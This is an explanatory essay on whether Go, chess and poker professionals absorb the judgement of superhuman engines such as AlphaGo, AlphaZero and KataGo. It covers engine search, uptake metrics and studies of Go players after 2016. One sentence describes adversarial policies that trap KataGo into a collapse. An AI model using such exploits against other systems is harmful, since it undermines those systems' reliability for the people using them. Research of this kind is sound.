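# Can human experts absorb a superhuman AI system's judgement?

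## What would it mean to absorb a machine's judgement?

Computer programs now play chess, Go, shogi and poker better than any person, and strong players study with them every day. It is harder to establish whether that study improves the players' own judgement once the computer is off. Researchers have mostly studied this in board games, where nobody disputes that the machine is better and every decision leaves a record.

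The best-known case dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn early to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that shocked players thought the operator might have made a mistake. According to DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves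 later. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and the professional player Fan Hui explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. A random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about thirty times as likely to produce the move.

Anyone who watched could play a fifth-line shoulder hit the next day, and Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge. Knowing when to play it is harder. Poker players faced the same problem in 2017, when the program Libratus beat top professionals with enormous "overbets", sometimes risking around $10,000 to win a pot of $100 or $200. Professionals had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. Dharna and colleagues cite Noam Brown, who led the Libratus work, as saying that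 the bet is extremely effective, but only in the right spots and with the right balance of strong and weak hands. A player who copies the bet without meeting those conditions makes the same mistake as the bad players.

### How an engine reaches its verdict

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is the cleanest example of how such a program judges a position, because one design covers chess, shogi and Go and it started each game from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a position $s$ and puts out two things at once:

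$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives every possible move a probability. The value estimate $v$ is a single number for the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a certain win.

The search then tests these first impressions. It runs a series of simulations, each of which walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the new value to the running average of every move on the path. At each fork the simulation follows the move $a$ with the largest

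$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after the move, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all the moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. A move with few visits gets a bonus in proportion to its policy probability, so the search starts with the moves the policy rates most likely. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and the search relies more on its measured value. In a match the program plays the move with the most visits.

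Move 37 fits this account well. AlphaGo was an older design with separate policy and value networks, and DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games, so its policy partly predicted what a strong human would play. The policy gave move 37 a very low probability. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasonably infers that the search must have found a very high value for the move to overcome this. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later engine, would have played the same shoulder hit after first inserting one exchange of moves, so the choice was not a quirk of one program.

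Training ties AlphaZero's two parts together. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations per move, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the search's final distribution over the moves, and the last term keeps the network's weights small. The first term pulls the value estimate towards real results. The second pulls the policy towards the search's verdict, so that the network gradually comes to propose at a glance what the search needed 800 simulations to find.

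A chess engine gives its user a move, a number and a main line, which is the continuation it predicts if both sides play well, but it gives no reasons. For example, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position in which most players would press on near the enemy king by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1. Its main line runs for seven more White moves, in which White regroups towards the other side of the board and comes out better.

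Other engines work differently. The version of the chess engine Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 evaluated a position with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its developers have since replaced that sum with a neural network but kept the search method, alpha-beta. Alpha-beta assumes the best reply at every turn and skips branches that cannot affect the outcome, whereas AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions in a branch. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the network's errors cancel, while alpha-beta passes the largest error back to the position being evaluated. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) lists KataGo, which plays Go, among the strong open-source programs that AlphaZero inspired. KataGo gives its users more information, predicting the score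 difference as well as the chance of winning. It also produces an ownership map, a number between −1 and +1 for each point on the board, which *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) uses as a forecast of who will control each point at the end of the game.

Engines report their evaluations on different scales. Go engines usually give a win probability. For chess, AlphaZero's $v$ converts to an expected score, $(v+1)/2$, in which a draw counts as half a win. An expected score of 50% can therefore mean a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time, and the difference matters to a human player. Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 is an advantage worth a pawn and a half. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero would resign at a 5% win rate, and Stockfish would resign after ten consecutive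 moves at −900, roughly the value of a queen.

Elo ratings, by contrast, measure players. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

which comes to 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Handicap games give a more tangible measure of the distance between people and machines. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, roughly one extra move at the start, and won two games out of three, as Lantz, in *go lives*, recounts.

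AlphaZero's value estimate, $v$, predicts the result when AlphaZero plays both sides. A person who takes over the position may not get that result, because holding the advantage may take a string of moves that only the engine would find. Cerioli and colleagues report that in balanced Go positions human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame, while those of the engines in their comparison seem to stay low throughout. A player could therefore learn the engine's value perfectly and still choose badly, because it can differ from the human value function, which is the expected result if a person of a given strength plays on.

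### What can pass to a person, and how deeply

A player might take over three things from a machine. The first is its evaluations, a feel for which of two positions is better and by how much. The second is its move preferences, a sense of which moves deserve a look before any calculation starts. Either can be accurate even if the player can't explain it. The third is a concept, a reusable piece of knowledge that helps in many positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept loosely, as any function that turns a position into a number, such as whether a side still has both its bishops or how freely its pieces can move. Schut and colleagues also require a concept to help with some task, contain nothing irrelevant, and transfer to another agent. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use that knowledge to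 pick out birds. The stricter definition is more useful here because players need concepts they can act on.

Experts can also differ in how deeply they absorb a machine's judgement. Suppose a Go player reviews her games with KataGo, and it recommends a fifth-line shoulder hit. If she plays the move on the screen, she is complying, which shows only that she can read a recommendation. If the same opening comes up in a tournament a week later and she plays the hit from memory, without a computer, she has learned something, though perhaps only the answer to one position. Now suppose an opponent departs from the opening, so that a neighbouring stone stands one line further over. If she can tell whether the hit still works, and doesn't play it when it fails, she has absorbed the judgement. A test of this must include positions where the hit is wrong, because otherwise someone who plays it everywhere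 would also pass.

Her choices might also understate what she has learned. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues what he learned from Diplodocus, a program built by Meta. When under attack, he now heads for safe regions such as Scandinavia instead of defending his home territory. He still declines to play the program's full opening as Germany, which stakes everything on an alliance with France. He suspects that it would raise his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away games he would otherwise do well in. Someone who looked only at his opening moves would conclude that he hadn't learned the lesson.

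### Calculation and knowledge

Whether people can absorb a machine's judgement depends on where the machine's strength comes from. Schut and colleagues list pure computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They group the last two as superhuman knowledge, which leaves two categories, computing power and knowledge.

Human learners cannot match a chess engine by calculating more. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster examines hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a traditional chess engine tens of millions. The 2017 AlphaZero paper reports speeds of 80 thousand positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. Someone who looked at one position every second would need 22 hours to get through one second of AlphaZero's search, and more than two years for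 one second of Stockfish's. Human planning depth grows with expertise, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes, but practice will not close gaps of that size. If an engine chooses a move solely because of something it found forty million positions into its search, a person can do little more than memorise the move.

Knowledge, by contrast, improves the judgement of a position before any searching starts. There is decent evidence that AlphaZero has a lot of it. It beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, and chess24 reports that it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a thirtieth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute that AlphaGo was better than all previous programs even with its search turned off.

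This doesn't show that the network alone outplays the best people. Earlier Go programs were a low standard, and McGrath and colleagues credit superhuman play to AlphaZero's network and search combined. There is also no guarantee that the knowledge is compact. Their AlphaZero network passes each position through 20 layers of 16,384 numbers each. If its skill comes down to some hundreds of ideas on the scale of king safety, people can hope to learn them. But it might equally consist of millions of small adjustments with no shorter description, which nobody could hold in their head. Researchers can investigate this by fitting simpler, readable models to an engine and checking how much of its judgement they reproduce.

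### Two overlapping circles

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, $H$ for what humans know and $M$ for what the machine knows. The overlap, $M \cap H$, holds ideas such as king safety, which AlphaZero learned by itself. $H - M$ holds what only people know. For example, *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent that sets KataGo a trap any strong human would notice and avoid. KataGo, with an estimated winning chance above 90% by move 9, falls into the trap and its position collapses. Schut and colleagues want to teach from the remaining region, $M - H$, and give move 37 as an example. They looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero and tested it on four grandmasters.

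The borders move over time. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study these new sequences. A fifth-line shoulder hit that belonged to $M - H$ in 2016 is presumably in the overlap today, at least for some players and some positions.

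That qualification points to a weakness in the drawing, which treats knowledge as separate items that a person either has or lacks. Every Go professional in 2016 already knew what a shoulder hit was, but lacked the judgement that one could work on the fifth line in that position. Schut and colleagues come close to this view when they conjecture that people carry fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero, having learned without those expectations, combines familiar concepts more freely. If so, much of $M - H$ consists of links between positions and familiar ideas. People can learn these links without a new vocabulary, which is encouraging, but a list of the machine's ideas would miss most of what there is to learn.

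*Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (Michie, 1988) set a standard for success long before any of these programs existed. It graded learning systems as weak, strong or ultra-strong. A weak learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than they could have by studying the data alone. AlphaZero meets the weak criterion but not the strong one, because its knowledge is spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers. Read literally, the definitions therefore stop it from being ultra-strong too, but a player who improves by studying its games has met the part of the ultra-strong criterion that matters to her.

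The demanding part of Michie's criterion is the comparison with studying the data alone. A Go player who improves after a year with KataGo has also had a year of practice, so only the improvement beyond what practice alone would have produced counts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns this into a measurement by comparing two groups. One briefly studies examples, and the other briefly studies the machine's explanation. The experimenters then take the material away and test both groups on fresh cases drawn at random. The difference between the groups' average scores is the effect of the machine's teaching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes making the same test a central aim for AI systems that do research, partly because language models can write persuasive explanations that misstate the real basis of their conclusions.

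The difference can also be negative. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games with the help of rules a machine had learned. People played significantly better than those who had taught themselves if the rules fell within what the researchers call a cognitive window, a limit on what a learner can take in and use, and significantly worse if the rules fell outside it.

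## How are uptake and rejection measured?

Researchers test whether players have absorbed an engine's judgement either by analysing records of finished games or by running experiments in which people answer before and after seeing the engine's answer. Both methods produce percentages, several of which can rise even when nobody has learned anything.

### Scoring the moves people play

The simplest measure is the move-match rate:

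$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{moves identical to the engine's first choice}}{\text{all moves}}$$

The match rate is the share of positions in which a player chooses the engine's move, so a player who finds it in 20 positions out of 50 has a match rate of 40%. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) had KataGo choose a move for each of 5.8 million decisions by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021, and about 40% of the professionals' moves were identical to KataGo's. The match rate counts all misses alike, so someone who plays the engine's second choice, which may be almost as good as the first, gets the same zero for that position as a chess player who gives away a queen.

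Measuring the loss in win probability fixes this:

$$\text{loss} = W(\text{engine's move}) - W(\text{player's move})$$

Here $W$ is the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances after the move. If KataGo gives its own move 55% and the player's move 52%, the loss is 3 percentage points. Shin and colleagues subtract the loss from 100 and call the result, 97 in this case, the Decision Quality Index.

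Win probability changes little once a game is nearly decided, which distorts the average loss. A careless move that lowers win probability by ten percentage points in a level position might lower it by only half a point when the player is already at 99%. Players who get far ahead or far behind early will therefore seem to play more accurately afterwards. KataGo's predicted score difference still responds to mistakes in decided games, but players who are ahead often give up a little territory on purpose to stay safe, and those moves look like errors on that measure.

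The loss also relies on the engine's value estimate, which can differ from the human value function. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, offer a second yardstick based on the human one. They write $V^H(s)$ for the human value of position $s$, and $Q^H(s,a)$ for the expected result if the player makes move $a$ and then carries on as usual. The benefit of a move is

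$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$$

Suppose a club player scores 0.50 on average from a given position. The engine's top choice is a sacrifice that wins by force, but the follow-up is so hard that the player would score only 0.48 after playing it. With a quiet rook move, the player would score 0.56. The sacrifice therefore has a benefit of −0.02 and the rook move a benefit of +0.06, yet both the match rate and the loss would count the rook move as a mistake.

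To estimate these values, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games between players rated from 400 to 2800. In a test on 20 players over 600 games, moves chosen by human value significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and did as well as Stockfish's moves for high-skill players. The usual engine loss is therefore a decent measure for grandmasters but a more doubtful one for everyone else.

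Some researchers also want to know whether players are doing anything new. Shin and colleagues look for the first move that takes a game out of the historical record, meaning that no earlier game in their collection began with the same sequence. If that is move $n$,

$$\text{Novelty Index} = 60 - n$$

because they examined the first 60 moves of each game. If the first nine moves had occurred together before and the tenth had not, the game scores 50. The index drifts downwards by itself, since every year adds more games to the record and pushes the first new move later, so a rise means more than it would on a steady scale. But novelty is no guide to quality. A player could score 59 by opening on a point that nobody had ever been foolish enough to try, and before the arrival of superhuman AI, new moves had a quality index about 0.6 points lower than other moves.

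### Scoring a change of mind

A game record doesn't reveal what the player would have done without the engine. Psychologists who study advice get around this by asking twice. In the judge–advisor system, which *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then makes a final one. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

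$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If a player puts White's chances at 50%, the engine gives 70%, and the player revises to 58%, the weight is $8/20 = 0.4$. A weight of 0 means the player ignored the engine, and 1 means the player fully adopted its estimate.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the measure to test how people treat advice from machines. They asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The 0.30 is in line with earlier studies, which found that people usually move 30–35% of the way towards advice, although they would do better to move halfway when the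 adviser is a random person who judges at least as well as they do.

Moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate is the wrong target when the adviser is a superhuman engine. If the player in the example is asked to predict a game between two engines, she should say 70%. But if she is estimating her own chances from the position, 58% might be exactly right, because she can't play the rest of the game like an engine. An experimenter who doesn't specify which question she is answering can't tell whether she discounted the engine's estimate for a good reason or out of stubbornness.

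The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, someone who goes from 69% to 71% after hearing 70% gets a weight of 2. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This limits the effect of extreme values on the average but hides outright rejection, since a player who hears 70% and moves from 50% down to 45% gets the same zero as one who stays at 50%. Averaging also hides differences between people. A mean of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way to the advice, or from four people in ten adopting it completely while six ignore it.

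A weight of zero also does not prove that the advice had no effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that when advice is close to people's first estimate, they often keep that estimate and become more confident in it. An engine that agrees with a grandmaster can therefore make her more confident without changing her estimate.

### Accepting and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

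For choices between distinct options, researchers can count how often people switch to the machine's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{switches to the machine's answer}}{\text{cases of initial disagreement}}$$

A measure of reliance must leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a chess player and an engine both initially choose the same knight move, the player's final choice of that move doesn't show that she relied on the engine.

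The switch fraction still doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, sort the disagreements into four outcomes:

| | The advice is right, the first answer was wrong | The advice is wrong, the first answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts the advice** | Correct reliance on the AI | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects the advice** | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

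Each column yields a rate. Relative AI reliance is the share of the left column in which the person accepts, and relative self-reliance is the share of the right column in which the person rejects:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct reliance on the AI}}{\text{correct reliance on the AI} + \text{under-reliance}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

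Someone who always gives in scores 100% and 0%, and someone who never listens scores 0% and 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system that was right half the time. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous, because participants who rejected seven in ten pieces of advice without reading them would have produced almost the same numbers. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants accepted right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This gap of about eight points is at least some evidence that they could distinguish right advice from wrong.

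The key measure is the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because a general rise in acceptance can look like better judgement. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples made people accept right advice more often and reject wrong advice less often.

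Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how little acceptance alone reveals. Take a system that is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If she accepts exactly the right ones, all her decisions are correct. If she spends her three rejections on right advice, she accepts all three wrong recommendations and ends up with four correct decisions. The same acceptance rate therefore fits any accuracy from 40% to 100%. If she can't tell good advice from bad, her expected accuracy is

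$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

which is worse than the 70% she would get by always accepting.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between losses caused by accepting advice too often or too rarely and losses caused by accepting the wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, the better of person and machine scores 70% alone, and a perfectly rational judge choosing between their answers would score 90%. A rational judge who had to accept advice exactly as often as the real participants did would score 85%, and the participants actually score 73%. Of the 20 points that cooperation could have added, the participants lost 5 by accepting advice at the wrong rate and 12 by failing to tell good advice from bad. Training them to tell the difference would help far more than a general appeal to trust the machine.

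These tools suit an adviser that is often wrong, so they fit chess and Go less well. As the machine's accuracy approaches 100%, the range that Schoeffer and colleagues describe shrinks to a line, and the person's accuracy equals her acceptance rate. Guo and colleagues' 20 points shrink towards zero, because a grandmaster's opinion adds almost nothing to Stockfish's evaluation. The right-hand column of the table also empties. A chess player with an engine on the screen should nearly always accept its advice, so her acceptance rate measures only compliance.

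### What each design can establish

How strong a conclusion a measure supports depends on who is compared with whom. Shin and colleagues compare play before and after superhuman programs arrived in 2016–17. Their statistical model compares each player's years with one another, so the arrival of a stronger generation can't by itself explain the improvement they found. Professionals also play without an engine, so they can't simply be following its advice during a game. But the design can only show when play changed. The researchers don't know who studied with a program or for how long, and any other change to professional training in those years would show up in the same before-and-after comparison.

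A comparison of players with more and less access to the machine gets closer to a cause. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the uneven spread of early chess computers. As INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game* recounts, the machines became popular in the West after their introduction in the late 1970s, but Soviet players couldn't get them because of a shortage of microchips. In designs of this kind the effect is a difference between two differences:

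$$(\text{exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{exposed}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{less exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{less exposed}_{\text{before}})$$

If Western players gained 60 rating points over some period and comparable Soviet players gained 40, the estimated effect of the computers would be 20 points. This assumes that both groups would have gained 40 without the computers, which nobody can check directly. The groups needn't have started out equally strong. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers helped by substituting for scarce human training partners, though players who trained with them missed out on typically human mistakes.

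Researchers who teach people something can test them before and after. Schut and colleagues did this with their four grandmasters, using new puzzles for the final test. The grandmasters scored better on the final test, but researchers can conclude that the teaching caused the gain only if they assume that the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and that the grandmasters wouldn't have improved anyway.

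Random assignment removes most of these worries, because chance alone decides who gets the teaching or the advice. It works even on narrow questions, as in the photograph experiment, where the groups differed only in the label on the advice. But it would be hard to keep a random half of Go professionals away from KataGo for a year, and experimenters mostly recruit whoever is available. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Their results may not carry over to experts. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

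If participants can still see the advice when they are tested, even a randomised trial may measure assistance rather than absorption. The players in Narayanan and colleagues' study got better results while the system was choosing some of their moves, so those results are evidence about assistance. Measuring absorption requires an unaided test on new problems, preferably after a delay. Randomised teaching followed by such a test is the strongest combination but also the rarest with real experts.

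### Where the scores mislead

Much of this research measures what players learn from an engine by comparing their moves with the engine's own. Shin and colleagues use KataGo to find the best move and to grade the human one, and Schut and colleagues count a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matches AlphaZero's move. A player's score therefore rises whether they adopt the engine's insights or its mistakes. KataGo would score 100 on an index built from its own choices, even when it fell into the trap that strong humans notice. Go professionals have also trained with several programs that learned in much the same way as KataGo, so if they picked up a quirk that all these programs share, it would look like progress.

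The remedy is to grade players with something other than the system that taught them. Stockfish, which searches differently from AlphaZero, could grade players who have studied AlphaZero's ideas, and for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, tables give the exact result under perfect play. Go has no comparable tables for whole-board positions in the middle of a game, and a second Go engine is likely to share some of the first one's biases. Game results can also serve as an independent measure, but only when some players have had more exposure to the AI than others, because they can't detect an improvement that everyone shares. If all professionals improved equally, they would beat each other as often as before and their Elo ratings wouldn't change.

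Players can also score well without understanding by memorising openings. Shin and colleagues ran several checks for this, and the improvement remained. They excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice. They also looked at moves after the twentieth, since 99% of games had left the historical record by move 21, and at replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's line. When measuring novelty, they added 600,000 engine moves to the record, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that a move copied from an engine would be less likely to count as new.

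These checks rule out a player reciting a whole memorised sequence, but they are weaker against the kind of memorisation professionals practise. A board can be new as a whole while one corner is familiar, and a well-prepared player has also memorised answers to common wrong replies. Shifting a nearby stone, as in the shoulder-hit example, is a stricter check.

Matches can also be cheap. When an opponent captures a queen, almost everyone recaptures, and the engine does too. A standard correction compares the observed match rate $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected from someone who has never studied with the engine:

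$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If players match the engine 40% of the time now and matched it 35% of the time before it existed, $\kappa$ is $0.05/0.65$, or about 0.08, much lower than the raw match rate of 40%. Researchers can estimate $p_e$ from old games or from a model that predicts human moves. A better test uses only positions where the engine's choice is clearly best and people rarely play it. Obvious moves would be unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 25% in those positions.

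Finally, people improve with practice. A grandmaster who has spent hours on difficult puzzles may do better on the next batch because she is warmed up or has worked out what kind of answer the experimenters want. A control group should therefore spend the same time on the same puzzles without seeing the engine's solutions. Half of each group should take the two tests in the opposite order, so that an easier second test isn't mistaken for learning. If the taught group rises from 30% to 50% and the control group from 30% to 42%, the teaching accounts for 8 of the 20 points. Most of the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study faced twelve puzzles, and on a test of that length 8 points is about one puzzle.

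## Did professional Go players improve after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, at least in the opening and as measured by Go engines. Two research teams found the improvement using different engines and different collections of games. It is harder to say how much of the gain is better judgement, because opening moves are the easiest to prepare at home and the evidence of improvement gets weaker as games reach positions that nobody has prepared.

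### A flat line and then a rise

Shin and colleagues have the longest record, covering the first 60 moves of professional games since 1950. Their Decision Quality Index uses win probabilities from KataGo, which simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision. The index stayed nearly flat for 66 years and turned sharply upwards after 2016–17, although the researchers had expected a gradual rise over the decades.

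One possible exception is that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have discovered better openings, failed to realise how good they were and returned to worse ones. If so, the players lacked a reliable evaluation of those openings, which an engine could have given them.

To measure the later change, the researchers distinguished between the first move in each game that made it differ from all earlier recorded games and the other, ordinary moves. The table gives average move quality in percentage points of win probability, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

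| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

The gain of 0.6 percentage points applies to every move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the losses simply add up, a player who improved this much while her opponents did not would be about 18 percentage points better off by move 60.

New moves improved by 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary ones. Players also departed from previously recorded games earlier than before. For decades, doing so had usually lowered the quality of their play, but after 2016–17 it barely did. Shin and colleagues think that AI may have encouraged players to explore, though they present this as an association rather than a proven cause.

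A less flattering explanation is that professionals screen their new ideas with an engine before playing them. A player with KataGo at home could check twenty ideas and bring only the two good ones to a tournament. Her new moves would then be much better even if her own judgement hadn't changed. The engine moves that the researchers added to the historical record only partly address this, because they came from games the engine played against itself, and a professional can check any move she likes, including ones the engine would never choose.

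### Watching AlphaGo was not enough

Professionals could replay AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol from March 2016 onwards, but DeepMind published a paper about the program without releasing the program itself. Players first got access to a superhuman engine in February 2017, when an update to the program Leela adopted AlphaGo's method. Leela Zero, a stronger successor modelled on AlphaGo Zero, followed within months. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared moves played before and after the February 2017 update. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019.

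Before the release, the average move lowered a player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Choi and colleagues found that this loss shrank by 0.756 points after the release, a reduction of almost a third. Players also made about a third fewer errors that lowered their win probability by ten points or more, so part of the improvement came from avoiding large mistakes.

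Move quality stayed roughly level until February 2017, including the eleven months when players could study AlphaGo's games but couldn't query it. It then rose gradually, by about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release and about 0.12 points in each quarter after that. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, similarly reports that merely observing an AI's actions may not have improved human decisions much, while observing its reasoning processes did seem to help.

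An engine on a player's own computer gives her much more information than a game record does. According to Choi and colleagues, it typically suggests three to five moves, gives a win probability for each and shows the next five to ten moves it predicts. If she tries a different move, it shows the best reply. Before engines, professionals learned from books, old games and group discussions, and had no way to quantify a mistake.

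Choi and colleagues quote two Korean newspaper interviews with Shin Jinseo, then the world's top-ranked player. He had trained with an engine since 2017, studying its suggested moves and then reviewing other positions. He also used it to predict his opponents' early moves. Players used to replay their games together and argue about which move had been the mistake, but he said the engine's win probabilities had made these discussions almost meaningless. Cerioli and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by Kang, Yoon and Lee, note that engines are now part of professionals' daily training.

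Some of what Shin Jinseo describes should build judgement. A player who compares her evaluation with the engine's thousands of times gets fast, accurate feedback, which is a good way to learn almost anything. But preparing by predicting an opponent's opening can win games without improving a player's judgement of unfamiliar positions.

Players might also have improved simply because they practised more. To test this, Choi and colleagues looked at Crazy Stone, an older kind of Go program released in 2015, and found no improvement after its release. They conclude that extra practice can't explain the later gains. This seems too strong, because Crazy Stone was rated just below 2,000 Elo, while the best humans were at around 3,800, so professionals would have got little useful practice from it. A superhuman engine provides both an opponent who is always available and accurate evaluations of play,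 and the test can't show which of the two helped.

### Who gained most

Nobody has data on how much each professional used an engine, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used engines to different degrees. Players under 27 in February 2017 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had played about equally well before then. When the players were split into thirds by age, the youngest third improved by about 0.34 points more than the oldest third, and the middle third by about 0.25 points more than the oldest.

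They also found a larger improvement in China and South Korea than in Japan, where professionals seem to have taken up engines more slowly. One expert told them that the Japanese regard Go as an art form. People in Japan also searched Google for AlphaGo about a twenty-fifth as often as people in China, relative to all searches, but this is weaker evidence because it measures public curiosity, not what professionals did at home. Older and Japanese players certainly used engines too, so both comparisons probably understate the effect.

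Skill made less difference to how much players improved. The best tenth improved by up to 45% and the weakest fifth by up to 49%, but the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the machines. This difference makes sense if the benefit comes from the machine's superior judgement, because Leela Zero is far stronger than every professional, so all of them can learn from it.

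Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–16 and 58.5% in 2017–19. Part of this increase would have happened anyway, since a teenager in 2015 was an experienced professional by 2019, while a 45-year-old was approaching 50. After Choi and colleagues allowed for rankings and differences between individual players, the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves explained about a fifth of that. The effect is modest, but it suggests that moves that engines rate highly help win games between humans.

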